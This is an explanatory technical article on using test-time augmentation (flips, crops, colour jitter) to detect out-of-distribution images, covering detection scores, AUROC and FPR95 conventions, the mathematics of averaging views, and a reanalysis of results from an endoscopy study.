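# Test-time augmentation for out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

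## Out-of-distribution scores and transforms at inference

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as its training data. For an image classifier, this means telling images of the classes it learned (in-distribution, or familiar, images) from images of anything else (out-of-distribution images, or outliers). Test-time augmentation is one family of techniques for doing this. An engineer flips, crops, recolours, corrupts or slightly shifts the test image, passes the altered copy through the unchanged classifier, and uses the output to judge how familiar the original is.

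### Why a classifier needs a detector

A classifier with K classes produces K raw numbers, called logits, which the softmax function turns into K probabilities that add up to one. There is no probability for "none of these", so a classifier of cats, dogs and horses divides all the probability among those three classes even when it is given a photograph of a teapot. The division is often lopsided because softmax exponentiates the logits, so a lead of 3 in the logits becomes a twentyfold lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top class a probability of 91% on average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, give the example of a crab that a model may confidently label "clapping", although nothing in the training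 set is related to crabs.

A probability of 91% therefore means little on its own, but it may still be lower than the probabilities real digits get. In the noise experiment, a randomly drawn digit scored higher than a randomly drawn noise image about 90% of the time. This difference is enough to build a detector, which computes a score S(x) for each image x, accepts the image as familiar if S(x) ≥ λ for a chosen threshold λ, and flags it as an outlier otherwise. Engineers usually set λ so that 95% of held-out familiar images pass, which requires no outliers. Such a detector is called post-hoc because it uses an already trained classifier without retraining it. Higher scores mean more familiar images here, but some papers use the opposite sign, which only reverses the inequality.

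*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines in-distribution images by class rather than picture quality, so a blurry dog is in-distribution for any classifier that learned dogs. This matters for test-time augmentation because transforms produce such images. Adding noise to a familiar photograph keeps its class but moves its pixels away from the training data, so its score may fall even though the class is known.

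### Scores from the logits

Three scores need only the classifier's output. Sort the logits from largest to smallest and call them z₁, z₂, … z_K. Then:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP) = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]
- Maximum logit = z₁
- Energy score = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

For a three-class classifier with logits 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.936, the maximum logit is 5, and the energy score is log 158.5 = 5.07.

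| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 5 | 5.07 |
| 2, −1, −2 | 0.936 | 2 | 2.07 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 0.495 | 5 | 5.70 |

The second row shows the scores after subtracting 3 from every logit. MSP is unchanged because it depends only on differences between logits, while the other two scores drop by 3. This was the main argument against MSP in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020). The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels part of the evidence. In the paper's example, a familiar photograph and a house-number image (an outlier for that network) had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

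In the third row, two classes tie, as two similar dog breeds might, so MSP falls by almost half while the maximum logit does not change. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argued that this happens constantly in classifiers with hundreds of fine-grained classes, where a low MSP may only mean that the exact breed is hard to pick. On a network trained on the scene dataset Places365, switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC (the share of familiar–outlier pairs that the score ranks correctly) from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten well-separated classes, the same switch raised it by 0.14 points.

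None of the three scores is best in every case. Even in Liu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results, MSP had the higher AUROC on two of the six outlier datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found MSP best on ResNet-50d, the energy score best on MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit best on a Swin Transformer.

The algebra also implies that a transform can affect the two scores differently. If flipping an image lowers all its logits equally, the energy score changes but MSP does not. If the flip instead makes the runner-up class catch up with the top class, as in going from the first row of the table to the third, MSP drops sharply while the energy score rises. The same flip can then look like evidence for an outlier under MSP and evidence against one under the energy score.

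### Scores from internal features

The logits are a linear function of the feature vector, the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. This last step discards information, so several detectors use the features instead. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) computes the average feature vector of each training class. Its score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features spread and vary together, to the nearest average. A 2021 study cited in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) showed that this score performs worse when outliers resemble the training classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses no class averages, and its score is minus the distance to the k-th nearest training image in feature space.

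Wang and colleagues' ViM combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, measures how much of the test image's feature vector lies outside them, and subtracts that residual, multiplied by a constant, from the energy score. The constant makes the average scaled residual on training images equal to their average maximum logit, which keeps the two terms on a similar scale. The best post-hoc detector still depends on the network, as Gursoy and Mansard (2026) found in *TriScore* when they tested four networks.

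### Near and far outliers

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on the outliers in the test. Near outliers closely resemble the training classes, and far outliers plainly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, OpenOOD's near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects. Its far group has handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Similarity of meaning is harder to define across the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, so Zhang and colleagues sorted OpenOOD's ImageNet outliers by how badly existing detectors did on them. They put SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in the far group. The ImageNet groups therefore partly reflect which datasets were hard for the detectors of 2023. Gursoy and Mansard still used the same split in 2026.

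*Decodable but Not Detectable* describes near outliers as the hardest case and the one that matters most for safety. It warns that if experimenters label a class from the classifier's training data as an outlier, the result reflects contamination rather than the detector's quality. Mislabelled outliers also distort results, because a detector that correctly accepts one is marked wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the subsets of the scene datasets Places and SUN commonly used as ImageNet outliers contain many images indistinguishable from in-distribution ones, and that the "bubbly" category in Textures overlaps with ImageNet's "bubble" class.

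### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on which group the experimenter calls "positive".

FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, depends on which class is treated as positive. If familiar images are the positives, FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar images. If outliers are the positives, it is the share of familiar images that the detector flags when it flags 95% of outliers. Both are percentages, and lower is better for both, so readers can't tell from the values in a results table which one was used.

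FPR95 can differ widely depending on whether familiar images or outliers are treated as the positive class. Suppose 94 of 100 familiar images score 10, the other six score 0, and all 100 outliers score 5. AUROC is 94%. Accepting 95 familiar images requires lowering the threshold to 0, which also accepts every outlier, so FPR95 is 100%. Catching 95 outliers requires a threshold just above 5, which flags six familiar images, so FPR95 is 6%. The first convention depends on the lowest-scoring familiar images and the second on the highest-scoring outliers. A transform that ruins the predictions for a few familiar images can therefore produce a very high FPR95 under the first convention and a low one under the second.

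Real detectors show the discrepancy as well. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) reports both versions for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six outlier datasets. A plain network accepted 51.70% of outliers under the first convention and flagged 30.84% of familiar images under the second. For a network trained with synthetic outliers (a method called VOS), the figures were 23.96% and 27.71%. VOS therefore cut the error by more than half under the first convention but by only about a tenth under the second. Neither convention always gives the higher error rate. On Textures alone, the VOS network accepted 46.32% of outliers but flagged 66.91% of familiar images.

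Becktor and colleagues complained that papers cite one another but switch between two definitions of the false-positive rate without comment. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count outliers accepted as familiar, as does the energy paper of Liu and colleagues. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and OpenOOD treat outliers as the positives, so they count familiar images flagged as outliers. Both definitions are still in use in 2026. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts outliers accepted, while Gursoy and Mansard count familiar images flagged. Lee and colleagues report a third measure, the percentage of outliers caught when 95% of familiar images pass, which can be subtracted from 100 to give the percentage of outliers accepted. Figures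 under the two main definitions can't be converted this way, so they can't be compared.

A deployed system could use a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images, but a threshold that catches 95% of outliers depends on the outliers, which nobody has in advance. Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge this, and for deployment they recommend a threshold that flags 5% of held-out familiar images.

### Transforms and what to do with a view

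A view is one version of the test image, original or transformed, that goes through the classifier. The usual transforms are mirror flips, mild crops and colour changes, and corruptions such as blur and noise. Some methods blend the test image with another image. Others use the classifier to compute the change. Liang and colleagues, for example, shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the top class. Most of these operations should leave a familiar object recognisable, but a mirrored letter or digit may no longer belong to its class.

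An engineer can use a transformed view of a test image in four ways. The original image might have a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.94, for instance, and its flipped view an MSP of 0.70.

The simplest method replaces the original image's score with the transformed copy's, such as 0.70 for a flipped copy. *TTA-OOD* (Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) does this with flipped and recoloured endoscopy images. Replacement helps only if the transform lowers the scores of outliers more than those of familiar images, because the original score is no longer used.

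The scores from different views of an image can be averaged, so scores of 0.94 and 0.70 give 0.82. Each view requires one pass through the network, and an engineer can add as many as the computing budget allows. In *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) average the scores of an image and its corrupted copies. This can help when corruption reduces the classifier's confidence more on out-of-distribution images it was overconfident about than on in-distribution images it was unsure about.

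A detector can also measure how much the views disagree, regardless of how high their scores are. In the example, the top probability has moved by 0.24, which would lower a consistency score, since that score is larger when the output changes less. Gursoy and Mansard compare the full list of class probabilities for the original with the lists for a mirrored copy and a central crop, which also captures probability moving between lower-ranked classes. Disagreement carries different information from confidence. An image with an MSP of 0.40 in every view can be consistent, and so can an image of a crab that the classifier labels "clapping" with or without mirroring.

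MixDiff, introduced in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024), applies the same perturbation to the test image and to a similar in-distribution reference image, then compares how the classifier's confidence changes. Suppose a flip lowers confidence from 0.94 to 0.70 on the test image, but only from 0.94 to 0.90 on the reference image. The test image's extra drop of 0.20 is evidence that it is an outlier. If the reference image had also fallen to 0.70, the drop would not be evidence of an outlier, because the flip would have affected both images equally.

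The abbreviation "TTA" can mean either test-time augmentation or test-time adaptation. Adaptation changes the model's weights in response to images that arrive after deployment, so an image's score can depend on the images that came before it. Augmentation changes only the input, so with a fixed set of transforms an image gets the same score whatever else the system has processed.

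## How a transform changes the separation of two sets of scores

Scoring a transformed copy of every image produces two new sets of scores, one for familiar images and one for outliers. The detector improves only if these sets overlap less than the original ones did. A short calculation shows what changes the overlap and why averaging several views can work better than any single view.

### The gap and the spread

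Pick one familiar image and one outlier at random and subtract the outlier's score from the familiar image's score. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The difference is then normal too. Its mean is the gap between the two group means, and its variance is the sum of the two group variances, because the two draws are independent. Therefore:

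AUROC = Φ[(μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

If familiar images have a mean score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and outliers have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the gap between the means is 0.20 and the square root of the summed variances is 0.25. AUROC is then Φ(0.20/0.25) = Φ(0.8) = 78.8%. The table shows three transforms that lower the means and leave the standard deviations unchanged.

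| Effect of the transform | Familiar mean | Outlier mean | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 78.8% |
| Lowers both means by 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 78.8% |
| Lowers familiar by 0.05, outliers by 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 88.5% |
| Lowers familiar by 0.15, outliers by 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 65.5% |

All three transforms lower the familiarity scores of outliers, but only one improves detection. Measuring only the effect on outliers therefore can't show whether a transform improves detection, because the scores of familiar images may fall by as much or more.

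A wider gap does not guarantee a higher AUROC. If a transform widens the gap to 0.25 but raises the standard deviations to 0.25 and 0.30, AUROC falls from 78.8% to 73.9%. This can happen when a transform affects images unevenly. For example, a crop may cut the object out of some photographs and leave it whole in others. Halving every score halves the gap and both standard deviations, so AUROC stays at 78.8%. Applying any increasing function to all the scores also leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on their order.

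These figures are illustrative. Real MSP values can't exceed 1 or fall below 1/K for a classifier with K classes, and for familiar images they usually cluster near 1. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15 would put about 9% of familiar images above 1. The formula is useful for working out whether a change raises or lowers AUROC, but it can't reliably predict a real detector's AUROC from the means and standard deviations of its scores.

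### Averaging the scores of several views

If a detector averages the scores of two views, its gap is the average of the two gaps. The gain has to come from the spread. For two scores A and B of the same image,

Var[(A + B)/2] = (σ_A² + σ_B² + 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / 4

where ρ is the correlation between A and B within one group, meaning among familiar images only or among outliers only. If both views have the same standard deviation σ, this simplifies to σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 1 the second view adds nothing, and with ρ = 0 it halves the variance.

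Adding an equally good second view to the example, with ρ = 0.3 in both groups, reduces the variances to 65% of their former size. The square root in the formula drops from 0.25 to about 0.202, and AUROC rises from 78.8% to about 83.9%.

If the second view is worse, with a gap of only 0.15 and the same standard deviations, its AUROC alone is 72.6%. Averaging the two views gives a gap of 0.175 and an AUROC of about 80.7%, which is still better than the original image alone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report this pattern for corrupted copies of an image. Discarding every transform that scores below the original when tested by itself can therefore remove useful views.

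The more correlated the two views are, the closer the second view's gap must be to the first's for averaging to help. With equal standard deviations, the average beats the original if the second view's gap is more than √(2 + 2ρ) − 1 times the first view's gap. That factor is 0.61 at ρ = 0.3 and 0.95 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, the view with a gap of 0.15 would make the average worse than the original, at 76.4%. High correlations are the realistic case. Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, expects the views' outputs to be very highly correlated because they all go through one classifier.

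Adding more views has diminishing returns. The variance of an average over M equally good views is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M], which approaches ρσ² as M grows. In the example, averaging can raise AUROC to at most about 92.8% if ρ = 0.3, but only about 80.0% if ρ = 0.9.

This limit is compatible with a proof in *RiSE* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that locates forged regions in images of text. *RiSE* shows that the variance of an average over M independently drawn transforms falls as 1/M, and that a confidence score computed from the average converges at a rate of 1/√M. The proof holds one image fixed, so the variance comes only from the random choice of transforms. AUROC also depends on lasting differences between images, which ρ measures. For example, a dark, cluttered photograph of a dog may score low in every view, and averaging will not raise its score to that of a clear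 photograph.

### Averaging scores or averaging probabilities

An engineer using MSP also has to decide whether to compute the MSP of each view and average the results, or to average the class probabilities across views first and then take the largest.

Suppose a three-class classifier outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for an image and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for its mirrored copy. Both views have an MSP of 0.90, so averaging the scores gives 0.90. Averaging the probabilities first gives (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), which has an MSP of 0.475. The classifier is confident in both views but predicts different classes, and only the second score reflects this disagreement.

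The second score can never be higher than the first. Write p_k(m) for the probability of class k in view m. No class can have a higher probability than the top class of the same view, so p_k(m) ≤ max_j p_j(m). Averaging both sides over the views shows that the average probability of class k is at most the average MSP. Since this is true of every class, it is true of the class with the largest average:

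max_k [average over m of p_k(m)] ≤ average over m of [max_k p_k(m)]

The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the average of several points is never more than the average of its values at those points. The maximum logit and the energy score are likewise convex functions of the logits, so averaging the logits and then computing either score gives at most the average of the separate scores.

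Let k* be the class with the largest average probability. The difference between the two sides is the average, over views m, of max_j p_j(m) − p_k*(m), which is how far k* trails the top class in view m. In the example, k* trails by 0 in one view and 0.85 in the other, so the difference is 0.425. If k* comes first in every view, the difference is zero, even if the classifier's confidence varies a lot.

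Averaging probabilities is therefore the same as averaging MSP and then subtracting a penalty for disagreement about the class. The penalty widens the gap if transforms change the predicted class of outliers more often, or more confidently, than that of familiar images. It has no effect on images whose predicted class stays put, and the class can change only if the original logit margin (the lead of the top logit over the second) was small compared with how far the transform moved the logits, as Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*

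Researchers know the inequality mainly from ensembles, in which several separately trained networks process the same image. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) uses it to show that an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. A network is calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 60% probability are right 60% of the time. Wu and Gales found that averaging calibrated networks generally makes the ensemble underconfident. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which studies ensembles that forecast El Niño, corrects this by rescaling the averaged probabilities. Underconfidence matters when someone reads the output as a probability, but it doesn't hurt an outlier detector if familiar images and outliers lose the same amount of confidence, as in the second row of the table.

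### Saturation and temperature

The same change in the logits can also change MSP by very different amounts. With two classes, MSP equals 1/(1 + e^−m), where m is the logit margin.

| Change in the logit margin | MSP before | MSP after | Drop in MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 6 | 0.9997 | 0.9975 | 0.002 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.222 |

The margin falls by 2 in both rows, but MSP drops about a hundred times more in the second. MSP saturates near 1, so even large changes in the margin barely change it. This is a problem for test-time augmentation because the outliers it most needs to catch are those the classifier is very confident about. A transform can remove a quarter of such an outlier's margin without visibly changing its MSP, while the same loss of margin sharply lowers the MSP of a familiar image that the classifier was less sure of.

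For a single view with two classes, saturation does not affect AUROC. A larger margin always means a higher MSP, so ranking the images by MSP gives the same order as ranking them by margin. For the same reason, dividing all the logits by a positive temperature T before softmax can't reorder the images in this two-class case, although a T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can change which of two images has the higher maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) compares an image with logits −2, −3 and −3 to one with logits 0, −0.1 and −3. The first has the higher MSP at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but the second has the higher MSP at T = 3 (0.428 against 0.411). In practice, the effect on a single view seems to be small. When Kalita and Singh used MSP to detect the images that each of 16 classifiers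 had misclassified, tuning the temperature left the average AUROC at 87.6%.

When a detector averages over views, temperature can change the ranking of images even with two classes. For example, it can change which of two images ranks higher when one has margins of 8 and 1 in its two views, the other has a margin of 3 in both, and the predicted class is the same in all four views.

| Temperature | Average MSP, margins 8 and 1 | Average MSP, margins 3 and 3 |
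|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 0.721 | 0.679 |

At T = 1, a margin of 8 gives an MSP only slightly higher than a margin of 3 does, so the weak view pulls the first image's score below the second's. Dividing the margins by 4 moves them all into the range where MSP is nearly linear, so the images are ranked by their average margin, which is 4.5 for the first and 3 for the second. Neither ranking is correct in general. At the low temperature, a single weak view can lower an image's score substantially, which helps if outliers tend to have such a view and in-distribution images do not.

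Temperature can change the class predicted from averaged probabilities, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out. If one view favours class A by a margin of 8 and two views each favour class B by 3, the average favours B at T = 1, with a probability of 0.635. At T = 4 it favours A, with a probability of 0.507. Two papers that both average probabilities therefore use different detectors if their temperatures differ.

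Averaging the logits before softmax avoids this dependence of the predicted class on temperature. *HEDGE* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, combines its networks this way, and two of them also average the logits of the original image and its mirrored copy. The paper argues that softmax squeezes large logit differences into nearly identical probabilities, so averaging afterwards can hide disagreement. This is true when views favour the same class by different margins, such as 8 and 3. When they favour different classes, however, averaging logits can hide the conflict. If one view favours A by 8 and the other favours B by 3, averaging the probabilities gives A 0.524, which is close to a tie. Averaging the logits gives A a margin of 2.5 and an MSP of 0.924, because the larger margin outweighs the smaller one.

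There is some evidence that averaging logits gives better accuracy than averaging probabilities. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined two to eight networks, some trained on audio and others on video, to recognise emotions. Averaging logits was the most accurate method at every ensemble size, and averaging raw probabilities was the least accurate. Averaging probabilities after tuning each network's temperature fell between the two. For outlier detection, *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) proposed omitting softmax and using the largest averaged logit as the score.

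### What averaging does for accuracy

Most theory of test-time augmentation is about classifying familiar images correctly. Kimura treats the output as a number that should be close to a true value and measures the error as the squared difference. The squared error of the averaged output is then

error of the average = average error of the views − ambiguity

where ambiguity is the average squared distance between each view's output and their mean. Ambiguity can't be negative, so the averaged output is never worse than its views are on average. If the views' errors also have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated, the error of an average over m views is only 1/m of theirs.

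The guarantee is only that the averaged output's squared error won't exceed the average squared error of the individual views. It can still exceed the error of the original image. Suppose the true value is 1, the original image gives 0.9 and a harmful crop gives 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The averaged output of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, which is below that average by the ambiguity of 0.04 but is nine times the error of the original image.

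Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, do compare with the original image, for two classes and two views that each cast a vote. If e is the error rate on original images, e′ the error rate on transformed ones and d the share of images on which the two votes differ, their result can be written as

change in risk = (e′ − e)/2 − d/4

Averaging therefore helps if the views' disagreement rate is more than twice the increase in error rate caused by the transform. With error rates of 20% and 24%, the views would have to disagree on more than 8% of images. But this result depends on how the formula counts ties. Two opposite votes average to zero, which squared error counts as a quarter of a wrong answer. If the classifier had to name a class and broke ties with a coin toss, a tie would count as half a wrong answer, the d/4 term would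 vanish, and averaging would be no better than picking a view at random. Real classifiers can break ties better than a coin toss because they also produce a confidence for each view, which votes discard.

In experiments, averaging usually helps a little. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, averaged the logits of 30 versions of each test image, made by combining two flips, five crops and three zoom levels. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 69.37% to 71.02% for ResNet-18 and from 75.78% to 76.91% for the larger ResNet-50. However, of the ResNet-18 predictions that changed, a little over a third ended up wrong. For example, a correctly labelled palace became a "dome" because crops favour small or off-centre objects.

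With a larger set of 128 transforms that included changes of colour and contrast, the gain for ResNet-18 shrank to half a percentage point, and the accuracy of a small network trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.37% to 73.41%. Bai and colleagues averaged the features of an image with those of variants made by a generative model, in a task with five new classes and one labelled example of each. The first variant raised accuracy from 60.01% to 62.90%, the second to 64.61% and the third only to 64.94%. Averaging can also fail. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that on medical images the average prediction over transforms differs systematically from the prediction for the original.

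### From accuracy to outlier detection

A transform can improve accuracy without improving outlier detection, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest for each image, whereas AUROC depends on how scores compare across images. If a transform lowers the confidence of every familiar image without changing its predicted class, accuracy stays the same but AUROC can fall sharply. Outliers also have no correct class, so averaging the predictions for their augmented views cannot bring the result closer to a correct answer.

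The mathematics does carry over if the two groups, familiar images and outliers, are treated as the classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that detection is such a two-class problem, and that several detectors with different errors can correct one another. They tested this on nine outlier datasets with five ResNet-50 networks trained separately on 200 ImageNet classes. In the table, entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the 200 classes, so low entropy indicates a familiar image.

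| Score | Mean AUROC, one network | Mean AUROC, five networks |
|---|---|---|
| MSP of the averaged probabilities | 84.47% | 86.67% |
| Entropy of the averaged probabilities | 85.98% | 88.21% |
| Average of the five entropies | 85.98% | 88.07% |
| Average of the five energy scores | 88.56% | 90.16% |

Averaging improved all of these scores by about two percentage points. The two entropy rows differ only in the order of averaging. The entropy of the averaged probabilities equals the average entropy plus a measure of disagreement between the networks, and including the disagreement changed the mean AUROC by only 0.14 points. Disagreement alone reached 83.46%, less than a single network's MSP, so the benefit in this experiment came almost entirely from averaging out errors.

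Averaging scores should help more with five networks than with five views, because each network has learned different weights. Even so, the networks' scores seem to be strongly correlated. On the iNaturalist outliers, averaging their energy scores raised AUROC from 90.78% to 92.43%. If the scores were normal with equal variances, this gain would imply a correlation of about 0.8. Scores for flipped or slightly shifted copies of an image from one network would probably be even more correlated, so averaging them would reduce the variance less and improve separation less, unless the transform also widened the gap between the two sets' mean scores.

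Kalita and Singh tested views directly, but for detecting misclassified images rather than outliers. They averaged confidence over mirrored copies and two-pixel shifts. For 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from 92.0% to 93.9%. For 13 networks pretrained on ImageNet, with only the last layer trained on CIFAR-10, averaging and plain MSP both gave 86.5%. They did not report results for the averaged score on outliers, and the gain may not transfer. Familiar images that the classifier gets wrong should score low in error detection but high in outlier detection, because they belong to classes the classifier learned.

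## Flipping and recolouring endoscopy images

In *TTA-OOD*, a July 2024 paper on endoscopy images of the digestive tract, Pokhrel and colleagues scored a transformed copy of each test image instead of the original. This takes one pass through the network per image, the same as an ordinary detector, but it can't average out errors across two views.

### The experiment

The images come from Kvasir v2, a public dataset with 1,000 endoscopy images in each of eight classes. The three familiar classes show healthy landmarks: the Z-line (where the oesophagus meets the stomach), the pylorus (the opening from the stomach into the small bowel) and the caecum (the start of the large bowel). The other five classes are the outliers. They show oesophagitis, polyps, ulcerative colitis, polyps that a doctor has dyed and lifted for removal, and the dyed margins left after removal. The aim is a detector that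 flags disease without being trained on any images of it.

Pokhrel and colleagues used 2,400 familiar images to train two networks, the convolutional network ResNet-18 and ViT-Small, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. ResNet-18 classified the landmarks with 98.57% accuracy and ViT-Small with 99.10%. The test set had 600 familiar images and all 5,000 outliers. The six scores were MSP, maximum logit, energy, the Mahalanobis score, ViM and ODIN (the method of Liang and colleagues, which makes its own small change to the pixel values). For each score, the researchers compared the original images with seven altered versions: a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, colour jitter (small random changes of colour), and the four combinations of these.

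Some of the outliers are very similar to the in-distribution images. Simula, the Norwegian laboratory that hosts the dataset, describes oesophagitis as a visible break in the lining of the oesophagus in relation to the Z-line, so many of these outliers probably show a diseased version of a landmark that the classifier has been trained on. Even a classifier trained on both classes confuses them. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026) trained a ResNet-50 on all eight classes of an earlier Kvasir release, which recognised only 81.8% of the oesophagitis images.

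### The hypothesis and the results

Pokhrel and colleagues expect a robust network to represent a familiar image in nearly the same way after a flip or a colour change. An unfamiliar image should move further in feature space, which should make it easier to recognise as an outlier. They also expect combined transforms to cause larger shifts than single ones, and so to separate familiar from unfamiliar images better.

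They conclude that test-time augmentation consistently improves all the scores. The table shows part of their results, with AUROC first and FPR95 second, both in percent. Every FPR95 value in the paper is a multiple of 0.02%, or one image in 5,000, so FPR95 must be the share of outliers accepted as familiar, not the share of familiar images flagged as outliers.

| Transform | MSP, ResNet-18 | MSP, ViT-Small | ViM, ResNet-18 | ViM, ViT-Small |
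|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.57 / 33.06 | 85.93 / 39.74 | 89.65 / 29.86 | 93.70 / 26.34 |
| Horizontal flip | 87.97 / 34.80 | 85.16 / 43.32 | 89.84 / 27.70 | 93.59 / 28.30 |
| Vertical flip | 87.72 / 34.42 | 87.04 / 36.50 | 89.50 / 26.42 | 93.54 / 22.08 |
| Colour jitter | 87.66 / 34.10 | 86.00 / 39.32 | 89.78 / 28.48 | 93.74 / 25.48 |
| Both flips | 87.98 / 34.90 | 86.35 / 36.58 | 90.37 / 26.70 | 92.83 / 20.92 |
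| Horizontal flip and jitter | 87.99 / 33.28 | 85.22 / 43.20 | 89.59 / 28.70 | 93.55 / 29.00 |
| Vertical flip and jitter | 87.57 / 32.46 | 87.14 / 36.16 | 89.42 / 27.92 | 93.86 / 20.98 |
| Both flips and jitter | 87.66 / 35.34 | 86.38 / 36.28 | 90.18 / 27.00 | 92.88 / 20.30 |

For MSP on ResNet-18, the best transform raised AUROC by only 0.42 points, and six of the seven transforms made FPR95 worse. On ViT-Small, a horizontal flip lowered MSP's AUROC by 0.77 points and a vertical flip raised it by 1.11.

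The horizontal flip raised AUROC for all six scores on ResNet-18 and lowered it for all six on ViT-Small. The hypothesis doesn't explain this difference, because both networks were trained on the same three classes and tested on the same kinds of outlier.

Six scores, seven transforms and two networks give 84 comparisons with the original images. AUROC rose in 44 of them, fell in 39 and stayed the same in one. On ResNet-18 it rose in 28 of 42, and on ViT-Small in 16 of 42. FPR95 improved more often, in 54 of the 84. AUROC rose about as often with combined transforms (25 of 48 comparisons) as with single ones (19 of 36).

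On ViT-Small, changing the score helped much more than adding a transform. Switching from MSP to ViM on the original images raised AUROC by 7.77 points, whereas the best transform added 1.21 points to MSP.

### When FPR95 improves and AUROC falls

The largest improvement in the paper is for ViM on ViT-Small with both flips and colour jitter. FPR95 fell from 26.34% to 20.30%, so the detector accepted 1,015 outliers instead of 1,317. But AUROC also fell, from 93.70% to 92.88%, so the detector correctly ranked about 25,000 fewer of the test set's 3 million pairs of a familiar image and an outlier.

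These results are compatible because AUROC averages the share of outliers rejected over every possible pass rate for familiar images, while FPR95 uses only the 95% pass rate. If the transform increases the share of outliers rejected at 95% but lowers AUROC, it must reduce that share at some other pass rates. A clinic willing to flag more than 5% of healthy images might therefore do better without the transform.

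The evidence for a real effect is strongest for the vertical flip. For ViM on ViT-Small, FPR95 was between 20.30% and 22.08% for the four versions with a vertical flip, and between 25.48% and 29.00% for the three without one. The vertical flip alone also lowered FPR95 in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and network. These 12 results are not independent, however, because all the scores for a network depend on the same weights and images.

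### Stronger colour changes

A drastic transform can make the groups harder to separate. Pokhrel and colleagues tried colour inversion, which turns pink tissue greenish blue, on ResNet-18. The AUROC of the maximum logit fell from 86.04% to 82.27%, and its FPR95 rose from 43.04% to 58.88%. ViM's performance dropped less, with AUROC falling from 89.65% to 89.16% and FPR95 rising from 29.86% to 33.94%. Inversion probably makes healthy tissue unfamiliar to the network too, in which case images of healthy tissue also shift, although the hypothesis requires them to stay in place.

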